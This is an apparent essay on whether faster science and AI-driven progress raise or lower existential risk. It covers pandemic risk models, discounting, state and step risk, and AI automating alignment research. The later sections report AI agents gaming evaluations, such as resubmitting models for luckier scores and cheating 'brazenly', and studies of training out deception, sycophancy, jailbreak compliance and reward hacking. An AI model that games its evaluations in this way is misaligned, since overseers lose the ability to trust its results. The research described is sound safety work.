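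Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees a 50% chance that the danger no longer depends on new discoveries in basic biology. Published papers may already contain the knowledge, which AI would then make usable. In that case, pausing science would give up the benefits without delaying the danger. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would lower the risk of extinction by producing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5) that faster science is not worth the risk.

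A 6% chance can still decide the question if the loss is large enough. Averaged over all of Clancy's cases, it amounts to an added extinction risk of about 1 in 70,000 for each year that science moves forward. That would outweigh the benefits for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing. This calculation excludes cases in which faster science prevents extinction, which could cancel the added risk altogether. Clancy chose not to do such a calculation because he distrusts models that go so far beyond past experience. His caution is reasonable, but it means he bases his conclusion that faster science is "very probably" good on how often it helps, not on how much is at stake.

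### Objections to the way the model values the future

The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research outside the usual journals, released reviews of the paper in November 2024. They include Hinge (2024), *Evaluation 1 of “The Returns to Science”*, and Lewis (2024), *Evaluation 3 of “The Returns to Science”*. Clancy replied a month later in *Authors’ response to Unjournal evaluations of “The Returns to Science”* (2024).

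When Clancy posted a summary online as *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, readers debated the discount rate. One pointed out that even a 1% rate gives people 10,000 years from now almost no weight. By that reasoning, people 10,000 years ago should have given up all of present civilisation for a slightly better meal. Another replied that nobody at the time could have known of such a choice, and that the discount rate represents this ignorance.

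The reply works for most policies, whose effects become impossible to trace after a few centuries. It works less well for extinction, because if everyone dies this century, we can be fairly sure that nobody will be alive in the next. The critic suggested a rate that falls over time, for example from 1% in the next few years to 0.1% over the next few hundred years and 0.01% over the next few thousand.

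The same critic thought even a threshold of 100,000 years of present wellbeing was easy to pass, because if people settled other planets and the population grew a thousandfold, they would enjoy that much wellbeing in a century. This assumes that a thousand times as many people make the world a thousand times better, and another commenter noted that many philosophers and most of the public do not share that view. Clancy's model can't settle this disagreement, though its conclusion depends heavily on it.

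### What AI has changed since 2023

Clancy based most of his 2% yearly chance of a transformed world on an Open Philanthropy panel, whose members gave a 10 to 45% chance of human-level AI by 2043. Progress since then makes 2% look low. At 5% a year, benefits that begin in 74 years would count for about 2% of their full value instead of 22%, while harm that begins in 15 years would still count for 46%. The case for science would then be much weaker, unless AI also shortened the wait for the benefits.

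AI could also raise the risk itself. Clancy cites a book that found the main obstacle to biological weapons was the difficulty of the research, not access to materials, and he expects AI to make the research easier. He also mentions an early paper on AI as a tutor for would-be attackers. Critics faulted the paper for not comparing the AI with an ordinary search engine.

Active Site, a nonprofit, made that kind of comparison in a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps novices with laboratory tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome, and then asked how the results had changed their views of biological risk. In recent work on AI and biological risk, superforecasters and experts have tended to agree more than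 they did in the tournament.

If AI doubled novices' success at laboratory tasks, the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic would not necessarily double. That risk also depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic, whether anyone stops them, and how quickly others can contain an outbreak.

By Clancy's break-even figures, AI would have to raise the added risk to about 63 times the superforecasters' estimate, or 3.4 times the experts' estimate, before pandemic deaths alone outweighed the benefits of science.

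### At ten times the pace

Clancy models the effects of one extra year of science. A tenfold speedup would not change his break-even risks if every benefit and harm grew in proportion, but several of his assumptions would fail.

By Clancy's own definition, a tenfold speedup would probably count as a change after which past trends are no longer a guide. He uses a century of data on income, health and the spread of technology, none of it from a period when discovery moved ten times as fast.

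The model also leaves out what people could do to prepare before the danger starts. When Clancy moved the time of perils from 15 years away to next year, the break-even risk in his simpler version fell only from 0.15% to 0.13%. In reality, governments could spend 15 years building vaccine factories, monitoring for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. If the danger required 15 years of discovery at the current pace and science ran ten times faster, they would have 18 months. The yearly risk would then probably be higher than the forecasters expected, because they were imagining a world with more time to prepare.

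Useful technologies would still have to spread. If AI cut the time between discovery and technology from 20 years to two, but adoption took as long as before, the average person would wait 56 years for the benefits instead of 74. Defences against a pandemic would face some of the same delays, since even a vaccine designed in a day has to be made and distributed before it protects anyone.

Clancy does offer a reason to think that speed could favour defence. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so those who do usually work in small groups, which get new technology later than governments and large companies do. If the number of technologies grows by a fraction g each year and small groups get each one T years late, large organisations have

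(1 + g)ᵀ

times as many. With growth of 2% a year and a 20-year delay, they have about 1.5 times as many. With growth of 20% a year, they have 38 times as many.

The extra advantage from faster science disappears if AI also shortens the delay. With growth of 20% a year but a delay of only two years, large organisations again have about 1.4 times as many technologies. Clancy considers a similar case, in which AI gives small groups some fraction of the technologies that only large organisations would otherwise have. If that fraction is a half, large organisations can never have more than twice as many technologies as small groups, however fast science moves. Even a large advantage would help only if it included a defence against the virus that someone released.

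Faster science might also end the danger sooner. About 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned covid, which shows how quickly researchers can turn to a new threat. The tournament's experts also expected the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic to fall by nearly 70% after 2050, although Clancy can't tell how much of the fall they attributed to science. If ending the time of perils requires the discoveries that would take 50 years at the normal pace, the experts' figures give a total extinction risk of about 1.1% at that pace and 0.11% at ten times the pace. This assumes that defences speed up as much as everything else and that the yearly risk does not rise.

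If defences did not speed up as much, faster science would have to make each year safer in some other way. Clancy calculates that moving science forward by a year would have to permanently cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to offset the danger starting a year earlier. A year of science has recently cut ordinary death rates by only about 0.26%.

Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risks separately, without worrying much about how they interact. That makes sense for the grants he had in mind, such as paying people to repeat important experiments, because the AI that might put dangerous knowledge to use is being developed separately from those grants. It makes less sense for a speedup driven by AI. His point that it may be too late to delay the danger by pausing biology is not a reason to speed up AI, because faster AI would itself bring the danger closer.

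## When progress brings forward its own end: models of speed and survival

Clancy's calculation concerns engineered pandemics, but the same worry applies to progress in general. If some future discovery is going to end civilisation, faster research will make that end come sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the usual argument for faster progress overlooks this.

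### Skipping a year

Ord imagines a short burst of progress that leaves civilisation permanently one year ahead of where it would have been. Everything moves forward together, including morals and institutions as well as science and technology. Let q(t) be the quality of life t years from now, and suppose that humanity comes to an end after T years. If the population stays the same, the total value of the future is the area under the curve:

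V = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord counts a good year the same whenever it happens. He defends this partly with evidence that people care little about timing when the benefits go to someone else.

After the advance, people in year t enjoy the quality of life they would otherwise have had in year t + 1. Suppose the end date is fixed, as it would be if humanity lasted until the sun burned out. The total becomes

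∫₀ᵀ q(t + 1) dt = V − (the first year) + (one extra year at the end)

People miss a year at today's quality and gain a year at the final quality, which is a good exchange if life keeps improving. But if the end also comes a year sooner, because some invention causes it, nothing replaces the missing year:

∫₀^(T−1) q(t + 1) dt = V − (the first year)

For example, suppose quality of life rises steadily from 1 today to 3 in 100 years, when humanity ends. The total is 100 years at an average of 2, or 200. Advancing progress by one year raises the total to about 202 if the end date is fixed, but lowers it to about 199 if the end also comes a year sooner. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that gets steadily better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer overall.

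We can't tell from the historical record which case we are in. Historians can show that vaccines and electricity made people's lives better, but not whether the same progress brought extinction closer. Ord thinks economists missed the problem because they usually assume in their models that progress continues forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due.

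He does not conclude that progress is bad, and he does not guess how humanity will end. Nor do we need to be sure that the end date is fixed. If the chance of this is p, the expected change from a one-year advance is

p × q(T) − q(0)

In the example, an advance is worthwhile if p is above a third. Ord notes that if the final years are ten times as good as the present, a p of 10% is enough, and he considers this a promising way to rescue the argument for progress. It works less well if civilisation declines before it ends, because the extra year at the end would be a poor one. But someone who thinks that life on Earth is bad overall today, perhaps because of factory farming, should be glad to skip a year of it even if the end comes sooner.

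### From one year to ten times the pace

A lasting tenfold speedup shortens every stage of history instead of skipping one year. If the end also comes ten times sooner, the total is

∫₀^(T/10) q(10t) dt = V/10

In the example, 100 years at an average quality of 2 become 10 years at the same average, and the total falls from 200 to 20. The people alive during those 10 years would see their lives improve very quickly. Most of the loss comes from later generations who would never be born.

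If the end date is fixed, the speedup is much better than a one-year advance. Quality of life reaches 3 after ten years, and if it stays there for the other 90, the total is 290. But the speedup also risks a larger loss, and to break even it needs a 67% chance that the end date is fixed, compared with about 33% for a one-year advance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a speedup that lasts a decade. If the pace then returned to normal, civilisation would be 90 years ahead. Even if civilisation also ended 90 years sooner, people would lose only nine-tenths of the value of the next century. If it would otherwise have lasted 10,000 years and kept improving, that is less than 1% of its future value. So V/10 is the right figure only if the faster pace continues until the end.

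### How faster growth could make people safer

Ord's examples take the end of humanity as given, but faster progress might also change whether a catastrophe happens at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it usually makes one less likely. They count both extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare as a catastrophe. The yearly risk of one is

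δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. The share they actually consume is x, which falls when they pay for safety or ban a dangerous but profitable technology. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk. The exponent α is positive, so new technology makes the world more dangerous unless people respond, and β is larger than both α and 1.

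In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people do nothing about safety, the risk doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level and spend all the extra income on safety, x halves, which cuts the doubled risk by three quarters, to half its original level.

The chance of surviving forever depends on the cumulative risk X, which is the yearly risk added up over all future time:

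S = e^(−X)

Faster growth lowers X partly because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, just as faster science could end Clancy's time of perils sooner.

Faster growth also makes people richer, and rich people will pay more for safety because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if they die. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ for how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is above 1, a planner who weighs consumption against safety accepts rising risk at first, then spends enough to push it towards zero. They call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution, which tends to rise as poor countries industrialise and fall once they can afford to clean up.

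In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year and the current risk is about 0.1% a year. The risk keeps rising for about another 25 years before it falls. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and it would rise by about 0.7 percentage points if the world suddenly jumped ten years ahead.

A lasting tenfold speedup would have a much larger effect. If each level of technology lasted a tenth as long and people were at least as careful at each level, the cumulative risk would fall from 0.43 to 0.043 or less, and the chance of survival would rise to about 96%.

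That result is compatible with Ord's V/10, though it looks like the opposite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, while V/10 assumes that one certainly will. If a catastrophe is certain, speed can still make it happen sooner. Catastrophe can also be certain in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model if γ is 1 or less, because the risk then never falls fast enough for anyone to survive indefinitely. When γ is below 1, faster growth can shorten the time civilisation is expected to last.

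### When speed and safety come apart

These results depend on protection keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies and tools improve only as time passes, however fast technology advances. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology speeds up enough, the chance of survival falls to zero.

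A less extreme version better matches a world where AI speeds up laboratories but not legislatures. Suppose that at the normal pace of progress, the danger from technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, where t is time. If technology advances ten times faster while protection keeps its normal pace, cumulative risk rises about 2.6-fold. That would reduce a civilisation's chance of survival from 82% to 60%.

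The argument about wealth also assumes that someone sets safety policy sensibly for the whole world. But rival countries and companies make many of these decisions separately, and each may leave the cost of safety to the others. Ord estimated that people spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and the benefits of work on smaller disasters. They accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and long-lasting.

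The philosopher David Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version for a different reason. According to *Summary*, an overview of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, that version treated consumption as the source of risk, although the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If so, people have no strong reason to expect less danger as they get richer. The 2024 model answers part of this objection by treating technology itself as dangerous, but it still assumes that people can make themselves safe enough by consuming less.

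### State risk and step risk

Whether speed helps depends partly on where the danger comes from. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risk and step risk to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a given condition. Nuclear war is an example, because 50 years with nuclear arsenals are more dangerous than five. A step risk comes from a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligent AI, and generally does not depend on how long people waited before it.

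The distinction also explains how Ord's argument fits with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. If this year carries a 0.2% state risk, skipping it avoids that risk. People lose one year of life at today's quality but gain a 0.2% better chance of having the rest of the future. That is worthwhile if the rest of the future is worth more than about 500 years at today's quality. But if the danger comes from an experiment that people have to carry out along the way, skipping a year only brings the experiment forward.

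Most real futures probably contain both kinds of risk. Suppose the world needs another 100 years of progress to become safe. Until then it faces a state risk of 0.2% a year, and it must also take one dangerous step that carries a 5% risk. At the normal pace, the state risk adds up to about 18%, and the chance of survival is 0.82 × 0.95, or 78%. At ten times the pace, the state risk lasts ten years and adds up to 2%. If the step is no more dangerous than before, the chance of survival rises to 93%.

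But haste might make the step more dangerous. A laboratory that would have tested a new system for two years might have only ten weeks. In this example, the speedup still improves the overall chance of survival unless it raises the step's risk above about 21%, roughly four times its original level.

That margin depends heavily on how dangerous the present is:

| State risk per year | Total over 100 years | Total over 10 years | Step risk above which tenfold speed is worse |
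|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 2% | 21% |
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 62% |

The lowest figure is close to the yearly extinction risk from engineered pandemics that Clancy derived from biosecurity experts' forecasts, and 0.1% is the current risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Someone who thinks the world is fairly safe today should therefore accept very little extra risk from faster progress.

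*State vs. step risk* suggests that step risks are the larger problem, because most state risks are natural and natural risks are small. But many human-made dangers are also state risks, including nuclear arsenals and Clancy's time of perils. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risks of waiting for advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of building it.

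### How much more dangerous haste makes each step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model danger that comes from developing technology rather than from having it. They add an exponent, ζ, for how strongly the yearly risk depends on speed. If development goes s times faster, the yearly risk is s^ζ times as high but lasts 1/s as long, so the cumulative risk is multiplied by

s^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. This is the case in Charles Jones's model of technology as Russian roulette, since pulling the trigger six times is equally dangerous whether it takes a minute or a year. If ζ is 2, a tenfold speedup makes each experiment ten times as dangerous.

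In the worked example, if ζ = 2, a tenfold speedup raises the step risk from 5% to about 40% and lowers the overall chance of survival from 78% to 59%. The safest pace would be about twice the normal one, with an 82% chance of survival. Tenfold speed is safer than the normal pace only if ζ is below about 1.65. Nobody has measured ζ, and it probably differs between fields. For example, running many drug trials at once need not make any of them more dangerous, but companies racing to release an AI model may each cut their testing.

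Good policy can also make speed safer here. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the planner respond, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in their simulation. But they admit their model exaggerates how cheaply people can make simultaneous experiments safe. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses protects against accidents at every laboratory in a city, but each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

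Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage from that version about cases in which risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In those cases the safest rate may be limited, but it is still above zero if there is any state risk. 2PM takes the paper as evidence that people should not slow down, but that does not follow, because the safest rate can be above zero and still below today's. If ζ is 2 and the state risk is 0.02% a year, the safest pace in the worked example is about 60% of the normal one.

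People may also be able to move quickly in general but wait before a dangerous step. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the state risk of waiting with the benefit of further safety work. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the step risk by no more than that year's state risk. Suppose the step risk starts at 5% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, while the state risk is 0.2% a year. The best wait is then about nine years, by which time the step risk is about 2%. For many of the cases in his 2026 paper, Bostrom similarly advises developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

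### Christiano's plateau

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014) that the overall pace of progress matters little in the very long run. Better technology improves people's lives now and helps them develop still better technology, which explains why progress has been good so far. But at some point, progress has to slow to almost nothing. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger, while our galaxy contains only about 10⁶⁹ atoms.

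Once progress levels off, people will have much the same lives whether their ancestors reached the plateau in 2200 or 2300. Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. This would make the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would happen 100 years sooner.

Extending the earlier example shows how small the gain from a speedup could be. Suppose quality of life rises from 1 to 3 over the next century and then stays at 3 until a fixed date a million years from now. Reaching 3 in ten years instead of 100 adds 90 units of value to a total of about three million, or 0.003%. If the speedup raised the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 33,000, the expected loss would exceed the gain.

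Christiano accepts that faster progress could matter for the long run if it helped people survive. But he thinks people create almost all the problems that could permanently change humanity's future, so faster progress brings these problems closer at almost the same rate as it improves people's ability to solve them. He therefore cares much more about which kinds of progress speed up (differential progress) than about how fast progress is overall.

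His argument is weaker for natural dangers, which do not come sooner when research speeds up. A civilisation that learns to deflect asteroids 90 years earlier is safe from them for an extra 90 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so complete protection for 90 years would reduce the total risk by at most about 0.01%. In the million-year example, that reduction could be worth more than three times as much as the better quality of life. But a similarly small increase in the danger from people's own inventions would cancel the benefit.

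Christiano's claim that problems and solutions speed up together is harder to defend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it fails for state risks, because faster progress lets people leave a dangerous period sooner. It also fails if AI speeds up the invention of weapons more than it speeds up treaties, in which case faster progress increases the risk. The pace of change could affect what kind of plateau people reach, and one under a permanent dictatorship would be much worse than a free one.

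### The people alive today

At the normal pace of progress, people alive today will never see the plateau. Christiano himself says the ordinary case for progress is correct if we consider only the next 100 years, or perhaps even 500.

In the same example, someone with 50 years left to live would see quality of life rise from 1 to 2 at the normal pace, for a total of 75. At ten times the pace, it would reach 3 after ten years and stay there, for a total of 140. Judged only by that total, the speedup would be worth an immediate risk of death of up to 46%, compared with 1 in 33,000 for someone who counts the whole million years.

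Few people hold either view in its pure form. Even Bostrom does not defend counting only people alive now as the correct view overall. Most parents care what happens to their children after their own deaths, and most people would not accept a 46% risk to the whole world to improve their own lives.

Even someone who counts only present people may not prefer speed. If they expect the dangerous step to come soon and go badly, they have a selfish reason to want more time. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

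Economists often compromise by discounting the future. Ord thinks this is the wrong way to defend progress. If an advance leaves humanity worse off overall, and looks good only because the calculation neglects people at the end of humanity's future, then it benefits people today at the expense of people later.

### The danger of standing still

These arguments don't show that people would be safe if progress stopped. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner argues that "it is stagnation that is risky". If the yearly risk stays above zero forever, a catastrophe will eventually happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats they would presumably be unlucky.

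Stopping one technology can also leave people relying on something worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing, so where campaigners delayed nuclear plants, power companies burned more coal.

But these are mainly arguments against stopping permanently. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a permanent halt would give civilisation an even chance of lasting about 700 years, while a ten-year pause would add a risk of only about 1%. If the dangers ahead came mostly from steps, and people used the ten years to make those steps safer, the pause might easily remove more risk than it added.

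A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* also pointed out that today's risk may be low while the peak ahead is very high. Suppose the world could stay as it is with a yearly risk of 0.02%, or cross a dangerous period with a 50% chance of reaching permanent safety. Staying put would give an 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years, but almost no chance of surviving the next 100,000. The better choice depends on how far into the future people care about, and on whether they could stop everyone from going ahead. If they could not, crossing quickly might still be safer than crossing slowly.

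Growth might also keep societies stable, since people compete less bitterly when everyone's income is rising. Ord finds this plausible but thinks it supports only a moderate pace. If societies are most stable when their economies grow by 3 to 5% a year, faster progress would help when growth is 2% but might do harm at 5%. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, a tenfold speedup means productivity grows by 12.5% a year.

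## Speeding up judgement: whether AI can make people wiser as well as better informed

In several models of progress and survival, faster progress is safe only if protection keeps up with technology. Many people hope that AI will make this possible. If AI sped up ethics, forecasting, safety research and collective decisions as much as it sped up technology, people would be as wise when each new capability arrived as they would have been at the normal pace.

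That would make a tenfold speedup no more dangerous than ordinary progress, but it would not close a gap that was already growing. Nobody can measure wisdom in percentages, but suppose for illustration that power grows by 2% a year and wisdom by 1%. Power then pulls ahead by about 10% in a decade. If both grow ten times faster, power pulls ahead about 2.7-fold in a decade, as much as it would otherwise have done in a century. Wisdom would have to speed up about twentyfold to stop the gap from growing, so it matters whether wisdom has lagged behind power until now.

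### Whether wisdom has fallen behind

Persson and Savulescu argue that science and schooling have greatly increased what people know, while moral teaching "has not been anything like as effective and quick". They fear that a single malicious person may soon be able to kill everyone. They want more research into making people kinder, for example with drugs that act on brain chemicals, and they think a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory.

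Bailey replies in *Too Smart for Our Own Good* that people became much less violent as they became richer. While Western incomes rose nearly 60-fold, England's yearly murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times. An average of six international conflicts were under way each year in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s.

The murder rate covers only a small part of what people mean by moral progress. It leaves out deaths in war, the abolition of slavery and the growth of factory farming. It also fell partly because doctors can now save people who would have died of their wounds in 1300. We can't tell from the number of wars how bad the next one might be. Bailey's figures also end before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

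Average behaviour is also a poor guide to the danger that Persson and Savulescu describe. If the whole world were as peaceful as England, there would still be about 49,000 murders a year. If one murderer in a million were able and willing to kill everyone, such a person would appear about once every 20 years. At the medieval murder rate there would be about two a year, so the fall in violence helps, but not nearly enough.

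Income is an equally poor measure of destructive power. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was as powerful as about 15,000 tonnes of ordinary explosive, and nobody's income had risen by a comparable amount. Persson and Savulescu concentrate on individual character and say less about institutions. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because of treaties, hotlines and military discipline, and partly because of luck. The evidence suggests that people have become gentler, but that their power to destroy has grown faster than their ability to control it.

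Bailey also points out that any treatment to make people kinder would need major scientific advances, and concludes that science should proceed at full speed. That conclusion is too broad, because the need for such a treatment is a reason to speed up the research that might produce it, but not work on viruses or bombs.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Safety research is where people have most directly tested the hope that AI can speed up judgement. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that building superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps in a very short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. An AI that matched the best of them could do the same work much sooner.

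Some of this work is already possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules).

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests, and the agents could see each other's scores before trying again. For each test, the score was

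share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

where 1 is a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, an ordinary average would give it 60%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. This discouraged the agents from fixing only the easiest test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

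The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten failures, the trained models also did better on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. If random variation typically moved a score by three points, the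 best of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it was.

Another result is harder to explain away. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference.

Agents may also be able to improve models more capable than themselves, as they must if safety research is to keep pace with AI. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the comparison covers only the ten failures.

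Another version of the paper has a title that fits the evidence better, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), because agents can't reduce a failure until someone has described it and found a way to measure it. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt needed a two-day test, five agents would make five attempts in the time they now take to make 150. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where it is easier to find out what works.

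Supervising the agents takes effort too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports more serious problems in three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when.

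### TASTE and the choice of what to study

An agent that can test 150 ideas does not need to know in advance which ones are promising, but researchers usually do, because a single study may take them months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether AI models have this kind of judgement.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each proposal. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Researchers who had not taken part in the relevant discussion agreed about which proposal was better about 77% of the time.

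The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. This was barely better than chance, since random guessing on the 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. The other models did no better than chance. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it was the only model that improved this way both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

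The human figure of 77% applies only to the clearest cases. Before their discussions, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, also close to chance. Discussion raised agreement only among judgements held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. On LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the people had been able to talk to each other and the models had not. One of the study's authors accepted that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

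Part of Fable 5's weakness may be easy to fix. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. In those 18 pairs, models tended to prefer the more direct answer, even though the instructions had told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how directly a proposal answered the question.

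### Why the two results differ

Chen's agents could succeed by trial and error. If each idea has a 2% chance of working well, an agent that tests 150 ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one good one, even if it chooses them at random. A model taking the TASTE test can't use trial and error, because it gets one choice per pair and never finds out whether it was right.

The two studies also measured success differently, Chen and colleagues by how the trained models behaved and Baig and colleagues by agreement with researchers. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right. Experts' ideas often fail. For three of the seven failures in Chen's study, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's other abilities. But better judgement is unlikely to explain the models' low agreement with the researchers, since swapping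 the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

The difference matters because some of the most important safety questions, such as whether the next AI system is safe enough to release, have no quick test. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could give a badly mistaken answer even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If there is a 5% chance that all five share the same blind spot, the chance that they all miss it rises to more than 1 in 20. The forum version of the paper acknowledges that human researchers share biases too. But ten times as many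 studies from the same AI would make people more confident without making shared mistakes less likely.

### Wei Dai's problem with philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, thinks this difficulty is deeper in philosophy. A company can train an AI in mathematics by rewarding proofs that a computer has checked, but philosophy has no agreed test of success, so the company doesn't know what to reward. It could reward arguments that people find convincing, but that might teach the AI to persuade people of falsehoods. Even if an AI made a breakthrough in ethics, people might be unable to tell it from a clever mistake.

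If Dai is right, AI will speed up the invention of new technologies more than it speeds up thinking about how to use them. Some of that thinking is urgent. For example, a company that can run a million copies of an AI system has to decide whether switching them off harms anyone, and nobody has settled that question.

One reply is that people also learn to spot bad arguments in philosophy, even when nobody can prove which conclusion is right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, try to teach AI in a similar way. They collected 951 criticisms of positions in ethics, politics, AI safety and other subjects, and rated how good each one was.

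One example concerns whether facts alone can show what someone ought to do. It starts from two supposed facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak criticism is that the first fact already contains an "ought", but that fact only reports what she believes. A better criticism is that the second fact contains a hidden "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

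Three raters gave the weak criticism an overall score of 0 to 0.05 out of 1, and the better one 0.95 to 1. This supports the view that people can agree about arguments while disagreeing about conclusions. The model Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of the weak criticism at 0.9. More capable models generally did better on the dataset, but extra reasoning time did not usually help.

The ratings are a fragile standard, though. One person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 criticisms, so a model trained on the ratings would partly learn Cooper's taste. The team's own long criticisms were almost always strong, and those written by AI were often weak, so a model could also score well by recognising the style. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) describes how the team combined three tests of this kind in August.

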